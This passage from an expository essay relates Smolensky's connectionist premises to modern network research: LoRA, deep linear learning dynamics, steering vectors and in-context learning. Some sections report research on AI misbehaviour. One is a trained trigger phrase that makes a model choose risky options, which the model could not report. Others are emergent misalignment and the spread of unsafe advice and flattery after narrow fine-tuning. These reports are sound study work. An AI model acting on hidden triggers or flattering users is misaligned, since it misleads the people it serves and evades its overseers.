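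Smolensky wrote that learning "generally" changes only the combination weights, which allows for exceptions. Liu and colleagues' networks are an exception because they learn their nonlinear functions. Liu and colleagues reported that these networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on small scientific tasks, though the language models discussed earlier use fixed nonlinear functions. The exception shows that Smolensky's premise describes how people usually build networks rather than a requirement of learning.

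### Wiring that works with one shared weight

Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, searched for networks that could do a task without having their weights trained. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and tested the network at six values of that weight, from −2 to 2. They kept the networks that had few connections and did well on average across these values, and made new ones from them by adding a unit, adding a connection or changing a unit's nonlinear function. The available functions included sine waves, steps and a bell-shaped curve.

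One task was to swing a pole upright by moving the cart it hangs from, then balance it. The table shows average rewards for the best network from the search and for an ordinary network with fixed wiring.

| Weights | Searched network | Ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a different random value for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| one random value for all connections | 515 | 7 |
| one value for all connections, chosen to work best | 723 | 8 |
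| every weight trained separately | 932 | 918 |

After full training, the two networks perform almost equally well. When all the weights share a single random value, only the searched network is useful, so most of its information about the task must be in its wiring and its choice of functions.

In one such network, described by Gaier and Ha, a bell-shaped function receives the speed at which the pole turns. Its output pushes the cart and is greatest when the pole is still. As the cart nears the edge of the track, connections from its position push it back. The cart slows, the pole swings faster and the function's output drops, so the cart snaps back towards the centre and the pole swings up. A different function in the same place would not have this effect.

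The method also works to some extent for classifying handwritten digits. The network found by the search classified 82.0 per cent of digits correctly on average with a random shared weight, and 91.9 per cent with the best shared weight. A linear classifier with thousands of trained weights classified 91.6 per cent correctly.

If we count a missing connection as a weight of zero, wiring is like Ramanujan and colleagues' masks and belongs to the linear part. The choice of functions doesn't belong to that part, however, so these networks count against both premises. They still depend on their weights in one respect, because the searched network fails when each connection has its own random value (first row of the table). Gaier and Ha attribute this failure mainly to inconsistent signs. They had originally tried to search with independent random weights. At one point the method seemed to work,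 but a bug had given every connection the same random value.

### Combination weights that attention computes

In a quasi-linear network, the combination weights are the same for every input and change only during training. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, also forms weighted sums, but it calculates some of the weights separately for each input.

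At every position, fixed learned matrices turn the activity into a query, a key and a value. Attention multiplies the query at the current position by the key at each position it can draw on, giving each of those positions a score. It then turns the scores into positive coefficients that add up to 1 and sums the values weighted by them.

Suppose two positions have keys 1 and 0 and values 10 and 20. A query of 1 gives scores of 1 and 0, which become coefficients of 0.73 and 0.27, so the result is about 12.7. A query of −1 gives scores of −1 and 0, the coefficients swap places, and the result is about 17.3. The coefficients that weight this sum are activities, so they change with the query while the stored parameters stay the same.

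Smolensky's first premise mostly holds for networks with attention, because the query and key matrices contain what the network has learned about which positions to combine, and these matrices are ordinary combination weights. But attention multiplies activities by one another, so his description of the network as quasi-linear does not apply.

Surprisingly, attention suits his conclusion better than tanh does. We can write the score for positions i and j as xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activities and M combines the query and key matrices. If we translate activities into concept strengths with x = Pc, the score becomes

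cᵢᵀ(PᵀMP)cⱼ.

This has the same form as before, with PᵀMP in place of M. The step from scores to coefficients is nonlinear, but it acts only on the scores, not on single units, so the translation doesn't change it. The weighted sum of values carries over as Smolensky's linear law does. An attention layer by itself therefore obeys the same kind of law at both levels, under the same conditions as Smolensky's. The feed-forward and normalisation layers of a transformer don't have this property.

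The matrices that determine the coefficients don't always need training. Dong (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the query and key matrices at random values and trained the rest of the transformer. The model still performed competitively at language modelling and formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Its coefficients still depend on the input, but training did not directly shape that dependence.

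Dong also built a network in which the coefficients themselves are random. Dong compared where this network succeeds and fails, and concluded that attention is largely responsible for reasoning from the context. Memorised knowledge depends mainly on the feed-forward layers, which work together with attention.

### How few numbers can adapt a trained model

In fine-tuning, the frozen parameters aren't random and already contain a great deal of knowledge. The most common way to save memory is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it with the formula

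W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

W is a frozen d × d weight matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × d, where r is smaller than d, and α scales the update. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The update changes only combination weights, as Smolensky's second premise implies it should.

To explain why so few numbers are enough, the guide cites Aghajanyan and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning needs to move a model in only a small number of directions. The guide suggests that fewer than 10,000 may be enough for one task in a model with 175 billion parameters.

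Reinforcement learning can work with even fewer trained parameters. A model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Tina* (2025) used reinforcement learning with LoRA on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had already learned to reason from the outputs of a stronger model. It treats the update as something that can be switched on and off. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists *Tina* among the studies that substantially improved reasoning by training a limited number of parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning leaves some parameters unchanged even when it is free to change all of them.

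The most extreme result comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained 13 numbers (26 bytes) in an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5, which then solved 91 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. On harder tests, they got 90 per cent of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters.

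The knowledge needed for school mathematics doesn't fit into 26 bytes. Each association in Zhong and Andreas's memory test takes 9 bits, so 26 bytes, or 208 bits, could store at most 23 of them. That isn't enough space for the multiplication table, let alone the meanings of the words in the questions. The model must have had this knowledge before training changed the 13 numbers, and its score of 91 per cent includes the questions it could already solve.

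Similarly, the two biases in the earlier, smaller example could switch the network from a rising function to a falling one because the network already had units for both. Someone who counted only the trained parameters would miss the frozen weights that made both functions possible.

The size of the update needed also depends on the training method. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as training with a reward for right answers. This is plausibly because the model also has to learn the wording and layout of the solutions, while the reward doesn't depend on these. Even so, an update 1,000 times larger than 13 parameters has only 13,000, a tiny fraction of the model's total.

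Training only some of a network's layers gives very different results when the rest are random. Zhong and Andreas trained about 10 million parameters in the outer layers of such a transformer on simple children's stories. It predicted text only about as well as a fully trained transformer with 0.7 million parameters, and the stories it wrote were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

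## What learning changes at the level of weights and at the level of concepts

The number of trained parameters limits how much information training can add, but it doesn't show how a network's concepts change with its weights. Smolensky described learning as gradually adjusting connection strengths, which shifts the harmony landscape, adapts old concepts and creates new ones. He contrasted this with the symbolic picture, in which learning means building and editing formulae.

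Even if concepts excite and inhibit one another through weighted connections, those connections generally don't change by the same learning rule as the connections between units. This is true of purely linear networks too, where the two levels match exactly as long as the weights stay fixed.

### The learning rule between concepts

Take a single linear layer that turns an input x into an output y = Wx. The learning rule from the coffee example, known as the delta rule, changes the weights by

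ΔW = η e xᵀ,

where η is the step size and e lists the errors of the output units.

To describe the same layer by concepts, put the patterns for the input concepts side by side as the columns of P, and the patterns for the output concepts as the columns of Q. An input with concept strengths a is then x = Pa, and we can write the error as e = Qẽ, where ẽ lists the error in each output concept. The translation goes like this:

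1. The weights between concepts are W̃ = Q⁻¹WP, by the same change of basis as before.
2. If W changes by ΔW, then W̃ changes by Q⁻¹ΔWP.
3. Substituting the delta rule gives Q⁻¹(η Qẽ aᵀPᵀ)P = η ẽ aᵀ(PᵀP).

A delta rule between concepts would be η ẽ aᵀ and nothing more. The extra factor PᵀP is a table of overlaps between the input patterns, where the overlap of two patterns is what we get by multiplying them unit by unit and adding up. The factor disappears only if the patterns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. (If they are at right angles but share some other length, only the step size changes.)

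For example, suppose two concepts have the patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and have an overlap of 0.6. An output unit starts with zero weights and is trained to output 1 for the first concept. One update with a step size of 0.5 changes its weights to (0.5, 0). Its response to the first concept rises to 0.5, and its response to the second, which never appeared in training, rises 0.6 times as much, to 0.3. A delta rule between concepts would have left the second response at 0.

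The concept level still has an exact law here, but the law requires a table of how much the concepts' patterns overlap, which plays no part while the weights are fixed. Two networks with the same weights between concepts respond identically to every mixture of concepts, but they can differ after a single training example because their patterns overlap by different amounts. Smolensky's argument from linear sums covers what a network does with its weights, but not how the weights between concepts will change.

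Superposition makes overlaps unavoidable. For three patterns spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, each overlap is −0.5, so training on one concept moves the response to each of the others half as far in the opposite direction. Overlaps can be smaller in larger layers. Two random directions in a layer of 1,000 units typically overlap by about 0.03, positively or negatively, so training on one concept barely affects any other single concept. But if the layer stores thousands of concepts, training on one slightly shifts the responses to many others at once.

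A network can learn to treat two overlapping concepts differently, but the overlap affects what it learns first. Suppose the output unit's target is 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, and the network is trained on both equally often. With small steps, the error that the two concepts share shrinks at a rate of 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, while the difference between their errors shrinks at a rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The network therefore learns what the concepts have in common four times as fast as what distinguishes them, and its response to the second concept rises from 0 to about 0.24 before falling back to 0.

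In networks with several layers, overlaps among the hidden and output patterns matter too, because they affect how errors travel back to the earlier weights.

### Concepts that grow one at a time

If the patterns are orthonormal, learning can have exact laws at the concept level even in a network with a hidden layer. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives such laws for deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but no nonlinear functions. These networks can compute only what a single linear layer can, but they learn differently, because the output depends on the product of two sets of weights and each set affects how fast the other changes.

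The training data are pairs of inputs and outputs, such as animals and their properties. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern over the inputs to one pattern over the outputs, with a strength s that measures how much of the data it accounts for. The input patterns are orthonormal, and so are the output patterns.

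Let p be the strength with which the network carries a mode into the hidden layer and q the strength with which it carries the mode out again. The network has learned the mode when the product a = pq equals s. Gradient descent, which moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error fastest, gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq),

where τ is a constant that depends on the step size. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

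τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Growth is slow when a is small, because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. It then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. From a starting value of 0.01, a mode of strength 4 reaches half its final value at 0.75τ, while a mode of strength 1 does so at 2.30τ. In a network without a hidden layer, the corresponding equation is τ da/dt = s − a. Starting from zero, every mode then reaches half its final value at 0.69τ, regardless of its strength.

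Saxe and colleagues derive this solution by assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the learning steps are small, and that the weights start out small and already sorted by mode, so that no mode interferes with another. In simulations, networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely. A network with tanh units behaved similarly on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the problem.

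In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used these laws to explain how children's concepts develop. One of their examples uses a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The calculation below uses these four items with a simplified list of properties. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Every item has its own input unit, and every mode starts at 0.01.

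| What the mode distinguishes | Strength | Half learned at | Final contribution to "canaries fly" | Final contribution to "salmon fly" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing (all four items alike) | 2.65 | 1.05τ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| animals from plants | 1.73 | 1.49τ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| canary from salmon | 1 | 2.30τ | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| oak from rose | 1 | 2.30τ | 0 | 0 |

The network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates canaries from salmon, because the broader distinction accounts for more of the data. Between these two stages, it represents both animals only as animals in general, so it partly attributes flying to both because the canary flies. Its output for "salmon fly" peaks at about 0.30 near 1.8τ and falls almost to zero by 4τ. Children make similar mistakes. Saxe and colleagues mention the belief that worms have bones, which no one could have learned from experience.

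They prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such temporary mistakes. The response that rose to 0.24 in the earlier example came from such a network, but the input patterns there overlapped, and the proof assumes that they don't.

These results matter for the dispute between symbolic and connectionist theories. Symbolic theories explain a child's move from one stage to the next by the sudden discovery of a rule, as Rogers and McClelland (2014) recount in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*. In the deep linear network, every weight changes smoothly and the same equation applies throughout, yet new distinctions appear in fairly abrupt steps. Smaller starting weights make these steps sharper relative to the wait before them. An abrupt change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a network, or a child, has acquired a rule.

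There is also a law about which categories a network can learn from noisy data. Suppose a category covers K₁ of N₁ items and K₂ of N₂ features, and that its features occur in its members with probability p and elsewhere with probability q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = [(p − q)²/(q(1 − q))] × K₁K₂/√(N₁N₂).

The network learns a category only if its coherence, C, is above 1, and learns it better the higher C is. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, C is 1.26 for a category of 40 items and 40 features, so the network learns it, but only 0.71 for a category of 30 items and 30 features, which the network doesn't learn.

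No individual weight appears in these laws. The theory fixes each item's hidden pattern only up to a rotation, so two networks can learn the same distinctions at the same times with completely different hidden units. This result, like Laakso and Cottrell's distances, counts against Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that such networks have nothing in common. But the networks are linear, so the result has the same limitation as Smolensky's proof for fixed weights. The modes also come from the statistics of the data, so they may not match the concepts a person would pick out.

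### Networks that are nearly linear in their weights

A network can be nonlinear in its inputs and still respond almost linearly to small changes in its weights. If training moves the weights only slightly, we can predict the change in an output from its slopes, which measure how much the output changes when each weight changes a little. Jacot and colleagues' theory of the neural tangent kernel (2018) applies this idea to very wide networks. With suitable starting weights, so many units contribute to each output of such a network that training has to change each weight very little. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) describes the theory as linearising networks and establishing when the linearisation is valid.

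The kernel is a table of overlaps, like PᵀP. The entry for two inputs is the sum, over all the weights, of the product of their slopes. If the network has a single output, a training step on one input changes the output for the other by the step size times the error times this entry. In a single linear layer, the slopes are the input activities, so the kernel is the table of overlaps between input patterns. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant throughout training, so the network learns by something very like the delta rule.

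The product a = pq shows when a prediction based on the initial slopes works. Suppose p and q both start at 10 and a has to rise from 100 to 101. Based on the initial slopes, each weight should grow by 0.05, which makes the product 101.0025, very close to the target. Now suppose p and q both start at 0.1 and a has to rise from 0.01 to 1. The initial slopes are so shallow that each weight would have to grow to 5.05, which makes the product 25.5 instead of 1. The prediction fails because the slopes grow as p and q grow.

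Researchers call training lazy when the slopes stay nearly fixed and rich when they change a lot. In lazy training, the hidden units' patterns barely change, and the network learns by recombining features that its random initial weights already provide. Learning a new feature means changing which inputs produce similar hidden patterns, which changes the kernel. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) studies exact learning dynamics in deep linear networks.

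Lazy training follows a simple, fixed law at the concept level only because the patterns that stand for concepts hardly change. If the network forms new patterns, its table of overlaps depends on what it has learned so far, so we can't predict the next step from the original table. The deep linear networks are unusual in that we can calculate how the slopes change.

### Sudden changes in transformers

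In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of arithmetic with remainders, leaving out some of the entries. The networks soon got the entries they had trained on right, but kept getting the missing ones wrong. After far more training, their accuracy on the missing entries rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues called this delayed improvement "grokking".

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a neural network added numbers and took the remainder after dividing by 113. The network added the numbers as rotations, much as we add hours on a clock face. This mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy on new problems jumped only later, as a training penalty that pushes weights towards zero removed the memorised answers.

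In the deep linear network, a mode's growth can also be hard to detect from the network's outputs. A mode that starts at a strength of 0.01 and ends at 1 has reached only 0.09 after half the time it takes to reach 0.5, although it has already grown ninefold. The theory of these networks doesn't explain grokking as it stands, because a deep linear network makes errors on its training examples until it learns the mode, whereas a grokking network gets them right early on and later improves only on new ones.

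Language models also learn in stages. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form within a short period early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier parts of a text. More recently, Sutter and colleagues used linear maps to follow a Pythia model through training and found no sign that the concept formed long before the behaviour.

### Fine-tuning that adds one direction

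Fine-tuning a language model may change millions of weights, but its effect on the model's activity can be simple. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) studies models that infer things not stated in any of their fine-tuning examples. In one task, a model trains on the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and can then give the city's real name. In another, a model trains on choices between risky and safe options that aren't labeled as such, and can then report whether it tends to take risks.

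They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a language model, with LoRA, the low-rank method described earlier. Updating a single layer often worked at least as well as updating all of them. They then measured what the update added to that layer's activity at 40 places in text, 20 in a training example and 20 in an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared every pair of these additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. On the three tasks they analysed this way, the similarities were nearly always close to 1 or −1.

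The update therefore acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a layer's activity. An update of the form uvᵀ, like the pieces into which Bushnaq and colleagues split weight matrices, could do this. If the layer's input has about the same component along v for every text, the update adds about the same multiple of u each time.

Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without changing any weights. On the risk, city and function tasks, the vectors did at least as well as LoRA. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the code name.

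Fine-tuning may have amplified a concept the model already had, such as caution, but the evidence for this is limited. When Wang and colleagues converted the direction for safe choices into words, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions", but also "clarinet". The directions for the other tasks weren't readable in this way. On the function task, training again from a different random start gave a vector that pointed in quite a different direction. None of these vectors was close to the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activity for the real function and its activity for the code name. Several directions can evidently have the same effect, so we can't treat any one of them as *the* direction for the concept.

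A constant vector can also have effects that vary with the input. Wang and colleagues trained one to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present. It worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same type, although the researchers added the same vector every time. They found some evidence that the vector changes what the last position attends to, so that the trigger has an effect only if it is there. (The model didn't learn to report that it had such a trigger, and LoRA failed at this too.)

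The same kind of shift appears when a model processes text unrelated to the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens. They then converted these averages into words, and added them to the model's activity while it generated text.

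For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to produce recipe-like text. Training only on sequences of numbers led another model to express a love of cats, and "cat" was among the words its average difference produced.

Minder and colleagues measured how informative these differences were by giving them to a language model and asking it to work out what each fine-tuned model had been trained on. It identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the models when it could question each one up to five times. Without the differences, it identified the subject for 39 per cent, even though it could question each one up to 50 times.

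The delta rule suggests why narrow training leaves such a trace. Suppose all the training inputs share a pattern m, which also occurs in ordinary text, and the errors all point in roughly the same direction e. Each update then contains the term η e mᵀ. These terms accumulate over training, while the parts specific to single examples partly cancel. Afterwards, any text that contains m pushes the activity towards e. A transformer isn't a linear layer, so this is only a rough account. But it implies that adding unrelated text to the training data should remove the trace, because in that text the push towards e is a mistake that training corrects.

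Minder and colleagues found much the same thing. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts already weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the language model could no longer reliably identify the subject. One of the three models they tested also learned the intended false facts less well with the extra text. When they removed the shift from models trained without extra text, all three predicted their fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted other text better. They regard the shift as a form of overfitting.

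Training a model to chat, which uses much more varied data, left little or no detectable trace. The finding that fine-tuning adds one direction may therefore apply mainly to narrow training, and we shouldn't assume it describes how most current models were trained.

### Narrow training with broad effects

If training on one concept also moves every concept that overlaps with it, narrow training can have broad effects. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful example also begins to behave harmfully elsewhere (Betley et al., 2025).

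In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can predict how far this spreads. They fine-tuned five language models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often each model gave unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs. They did the same with flattery, training on legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate, amount of data, length of training and several other settings.

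They put the rates on the probit scale, which replaces a percentage with a position on the bell curve. On this scale 16 per cent becomes about −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. For each pair of subjects, they then fitted a straight line,

z_new = α + β z_trained,

where z_trained is the rate on the subject of the training data, z_new is the rate on the other subject, and β is the slope. In all 14 fits that pooled the five models, the line accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variation. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned about the original subject.

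The slope did depend on which layers the researchers trained. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. For example, if α were −0.5 (an invented value) and unsafe medical answers rose from 50 to 84 per cent, unsafe repair advice would rise from 31 to 55 per cent with the steeper slope, but only to 45 per cent with the shallower one. For flattery, the slope was about 1 whichever layers they trained, so flattery spread to new subjects almost completely.

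This is an approximate law of the kind Smolensky expected. It relates two kinds of behaviour without reference to weights, and its error can be measured, but when it applies depends partly on which layers changed, which is a fact about the unit level. The error is larger for models not used in the fit. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted each model from the other four, the line accounted for a median of 94 per cent of the variation for flattery but only 67 per cent for unsafe advice. The slope from sports to medicine was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other models.

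The slope resembles the overlap of 0.6 in the delta-rule example, since both measure how much training on one subject affects another. But Mukherjee and colleagues measured only behaviour and did not derive the slope from overlaps between patterns. They also added an unsafe direction to one model's activity without changing its weights. This had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope did not fall steadily from early layers to late ones as it did with fine-tuning. Adding a direction therefore does not fully substitute for training the weights, even if it produces similar answers.

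### Gaining knowledge and using it better

When fine-tuning steers a model towards a concept it already had, it isn't obvious that the model has learned anything new. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) draws a distinction that helps answer this question. It builds on Allen Newell's idea of the knowledge level, which treats a system as a perfectly rational agent with whatever goals and beliefs would explain what it does. Such an agent knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. The knowledge level is more abstract than the concept level because it ignores the system's internal patterns.

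One of Dietterich's examples is LEX, a program that solved integrals. It started with the standard operations of integration and could solve any solvable problem by trying them in every order, given enough time and memory. With practice, it learned which operations to try first. This made it faster but changed nothing at the knowledge level, because it already "knew" how to solve every solvable problem. Dietterich called this symbol-level learning.

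A database containing the rule that all men are mortal learns at the knowledge level when a user tells it that Homer is a man, because it can then conclude that Homer is mortal. Other programs draw conclusions that don't follow logically from their input. From a few examples of pretty and plain objects, AQ11 could infer that everything big or red is pretty. Dietterich argued that a knowledge-level description can't predict such conclusions, because they depend on the form in which the program writes its rules. Neural networks draw conclusions of this kind whenever they answer correctly on new inputs, and overlaps between patterns partly determine which ones they draw.

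Reinforcement learning on mathematics looks more like LEX. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors improved language models about as much as full training for nearly every combination of model and data set. If a steering vector can only amplify features a network already has, as the paper assumes, then most of the improvement came from using existing abilities better. That assumption isn't safe in general, because Wang and colleagues' trigger experiment shows that a constant vector can produce a new conditional behaviour.

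Dietterich also required that a system which learns at the knowledge level still be able to answer every question it could answer before, plus at least one more. Fine-tuning often does not meet this requirement. If a model picks up false facts about baking and gets worse at predicting ordinary text, it has exchanged some knowledge for other knowledge, which his definition excludes.

The classification also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Someone who knows the rules of chess already knows, at the knowledge level, how to play perfectly, so a grandmaster's years of study would count as learning nothing. Dietterich found this unsatisfying and proposed dividing the grandmaster into two parts: one that knows the rules and could in principle search every possible game, and a store of good and bad positions that grows with study. We can divide the model that learned school mathematics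 with 13 trainable numbers in the same way. Its frozen weights learned nothing, while training added information to the 13 numbers about how to use those weights to get a reward.

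## Learning from the prompt with no change to the weights

Smolensky thought a network could know how to do a task in two ways. A fluent speaker has what he called P-knowledge, in which connections apply thousands of constraints on words, grammar and meaning all at once. A beginner with S-knowledge recalls a few memorised rules one at a time and carries each one out.

S-knowledge is quick to acquire, because repeatedly reciting a rule is usually enough to store it. P-knowledge takes much more experience, because each constraint has to work alongside all the others in the same connections. Smolensky's example is a child who already says "went" and then starts saying "goed". The connections that produced "went" were good enough for a small vocabulary of mostly irregular verbs. As the child learns many regular verbs, other connections strongly favour an "-ed" ending, and "went" needs much more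 practice. Practice turns S-knowledge into P-knowledge, because following a stored rule gives the network experience to learn from.

He placed both kinds of knowledge in the connections, because a network needs connections even to recall a stored rule. But he mentioned in passing that a person can follow a rule written on paper. The reader's network needs no connections to store that rule, because the reader can get it from the page each time. While the reader follows the rule, it exists in the network only as activity.

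A language model's prompt is like that piece of paper, except that it often contains examples instead of a rule. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. They first observed it in 2020 in GPT-3, which nobody had specifically trained to do it. If this counts as learning, it is a very common exception to the premise that learning generally changes only the weights.

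### Gradient descent inside attention

One explanation is that attention performs the same kind of calculation as training. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked this out in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* for a simplified attention layer that uses its scores directly, without turning them into positive coefficients that add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. Gradient descent could fit the model y = wx like this:

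1. Start with w = 0, so the errors are 2 and 4.
2. Multiply each error by its input and take the average, which is (2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/2 = 5.
3. Take a step of size 0.4, so that w becomes 2.
4. Predict 2 × 3 = 6.

The attention layer gets the same answer without ever calculating w:

1. Use each example's x as its key and its y as its value, and use 3 as the query.
2. Multiply the query by each key, which gives scores of 3 and 6.
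3. Add up the values weighted by their scores, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30.
4. Multiply by 0.2, a stored weight equal to the step size divided by the number of examples. The result is 6.

With N examples, both methods compute (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx). Gradient descent sums over the examples before multiplying by the new input x, while attention multiplies each example by x before summing. The order doesn't matter because every step is linear. If gradient descent starts from nonzero weights W₀, the attention layer can use the errors yᵢ − W₀xᵢ as its values, and the result is an averaged step of the delta rule.

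If the prompt instead pairs 1 with −1 and 2 with −2, the same layer outputs −3. Its weights encode the step size and the use of x as the key and y as the value, but neither of the two rules.

This shows only that a layer could work this way. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained such a layer on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples. Its predictions nearly matched those of gradient descent, and its weights nearly matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale. When the inputs were larger than in training, gradient descent with the same step size did badly, and the trained layer did badly in the same way. These shared errors are good evidence of a shared algorithm, and this case fits better than most with the view that networks implement algorithms.

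Language models differ much more from this example. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025) questions whether plain self-attention is suitable for in-context learning in general.

Part of the reply is that the match holds in somewhat more realistic settings. Trained networks with ordinary attention and slight changes to the architecture still resembled the construction, though less closely. In text, an input and its output usually occupy separate tokens. A two-layer network trained on prompts in this format seemed to learn to copy each pair into one token, and then did as well as a single step of gradient descent. Damai Dai and colleagues also found evidence of a connection with gradient descent in GPT models doing classification tasks. This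 is weaker evidence than finding the predicted weights, which is possible in the one-layer case.

### A prompt as a change to one matrix

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an equivalence that doesn't depend on how attention works. In a transformer, a feed-forward layer takes the output of attention and multiplies it by a matrix W. Let a be the output of attention for the query alone, and a + d its output when the prompt also contains examples. One can delete the examples and still get the same result by replacing W with

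W′ = W + (Wd)aᵀ/(aᵀa),

because W′a = Wa + Wd = W(a + d). The added matrix is a column of numbers times a row, so it has rank one, like the edits with which Meng and colleagues changed single facts.

The formula holds only if a is not zero and the examples affect the feed-forward layer only through attention's output at that position. Many other matrices would work, but this one changes W the least, measured by the sum of the squared changes. In an ordinary transformer, a skip connection also carries attention's output past the feed-forward layer, so one must also add d to the block's output, and make both changes in every block. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer transformer, and the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

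For example, let W be the single row (3, 1), and let a = (1, 2) and d = (1, 0). Without the examples, the layer computes 3 + 2 = 5, and with them 6 + 2 = 8. The formula gives W′ = (3.6, 2.2), and W′a is 3.6 + 4.4 = 8. Suppose another query has a = (2, −1), and the examples shift it by the same d. The correct result with the examples is 9 − 1 = 8, but W′ gives 7.2 − 2.2 = 5, the same as W gives without them. The second query needs a different matrix, so in general the prompt isn't equivalent to one new set of weights.

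It is also unclear how much the equivalence explains. It holds for any prompt and any weights, even random ones, so an untrained network that gains nothing from its examples satisfies it exactly too. Dherin and colleagues point out that the network never performs the update. They also describe the successive updates as gradient descent, but concede that one can write any sequence of added changes in that form. The formula also covers recurrent networks, which tend to be worse at in-context learning, so an equivalent change to the weights can't by itself explain why transformers are good at it.

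The particular updates can still be informative. On linear regression, Dherin and colleagues compared them with the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that both pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at a similar rate. In a one-layer transformer, they also fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 queries at once. It approximated the effect of the prompt on new queries too, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more queries. This comes closer to a real substitute for the prompt, but only for regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula, again with a rank-one update, and leaves models trained on language to future work.

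### Compressing the examples into a vector

Experiments on language models themselves suggest a simpler picture, in which the model condenses the examples into one pattern of activity that represents the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested this as follows:

1. Give the model the examples, followed by an unrelated query such as "Plum →".
2. Record the activity at the last arrow in a middle layer. This is the task vector.
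3. Give the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and put the task vector in place of the activity at the arrow in the same layer.

The unrelated query prevents the vector from containing the answer for corn. Across 18 simple tasks, including translation and finding a country's capital, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, they kept only 10 to 20 per cent of it.

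Hendel and colleagues also made the two sources of information conflict by leaving the examples of one task in the prompt and inserting the vector for a different task.

| Task in the prompt | Task of the inserted vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no vector inserted | Accuracy on the vector's task, vector inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| give the next letter | change to upper case | 92% | 77% |
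| give the last item of a list | give the first item | 95% | 78% |
| change present tense to past | change present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

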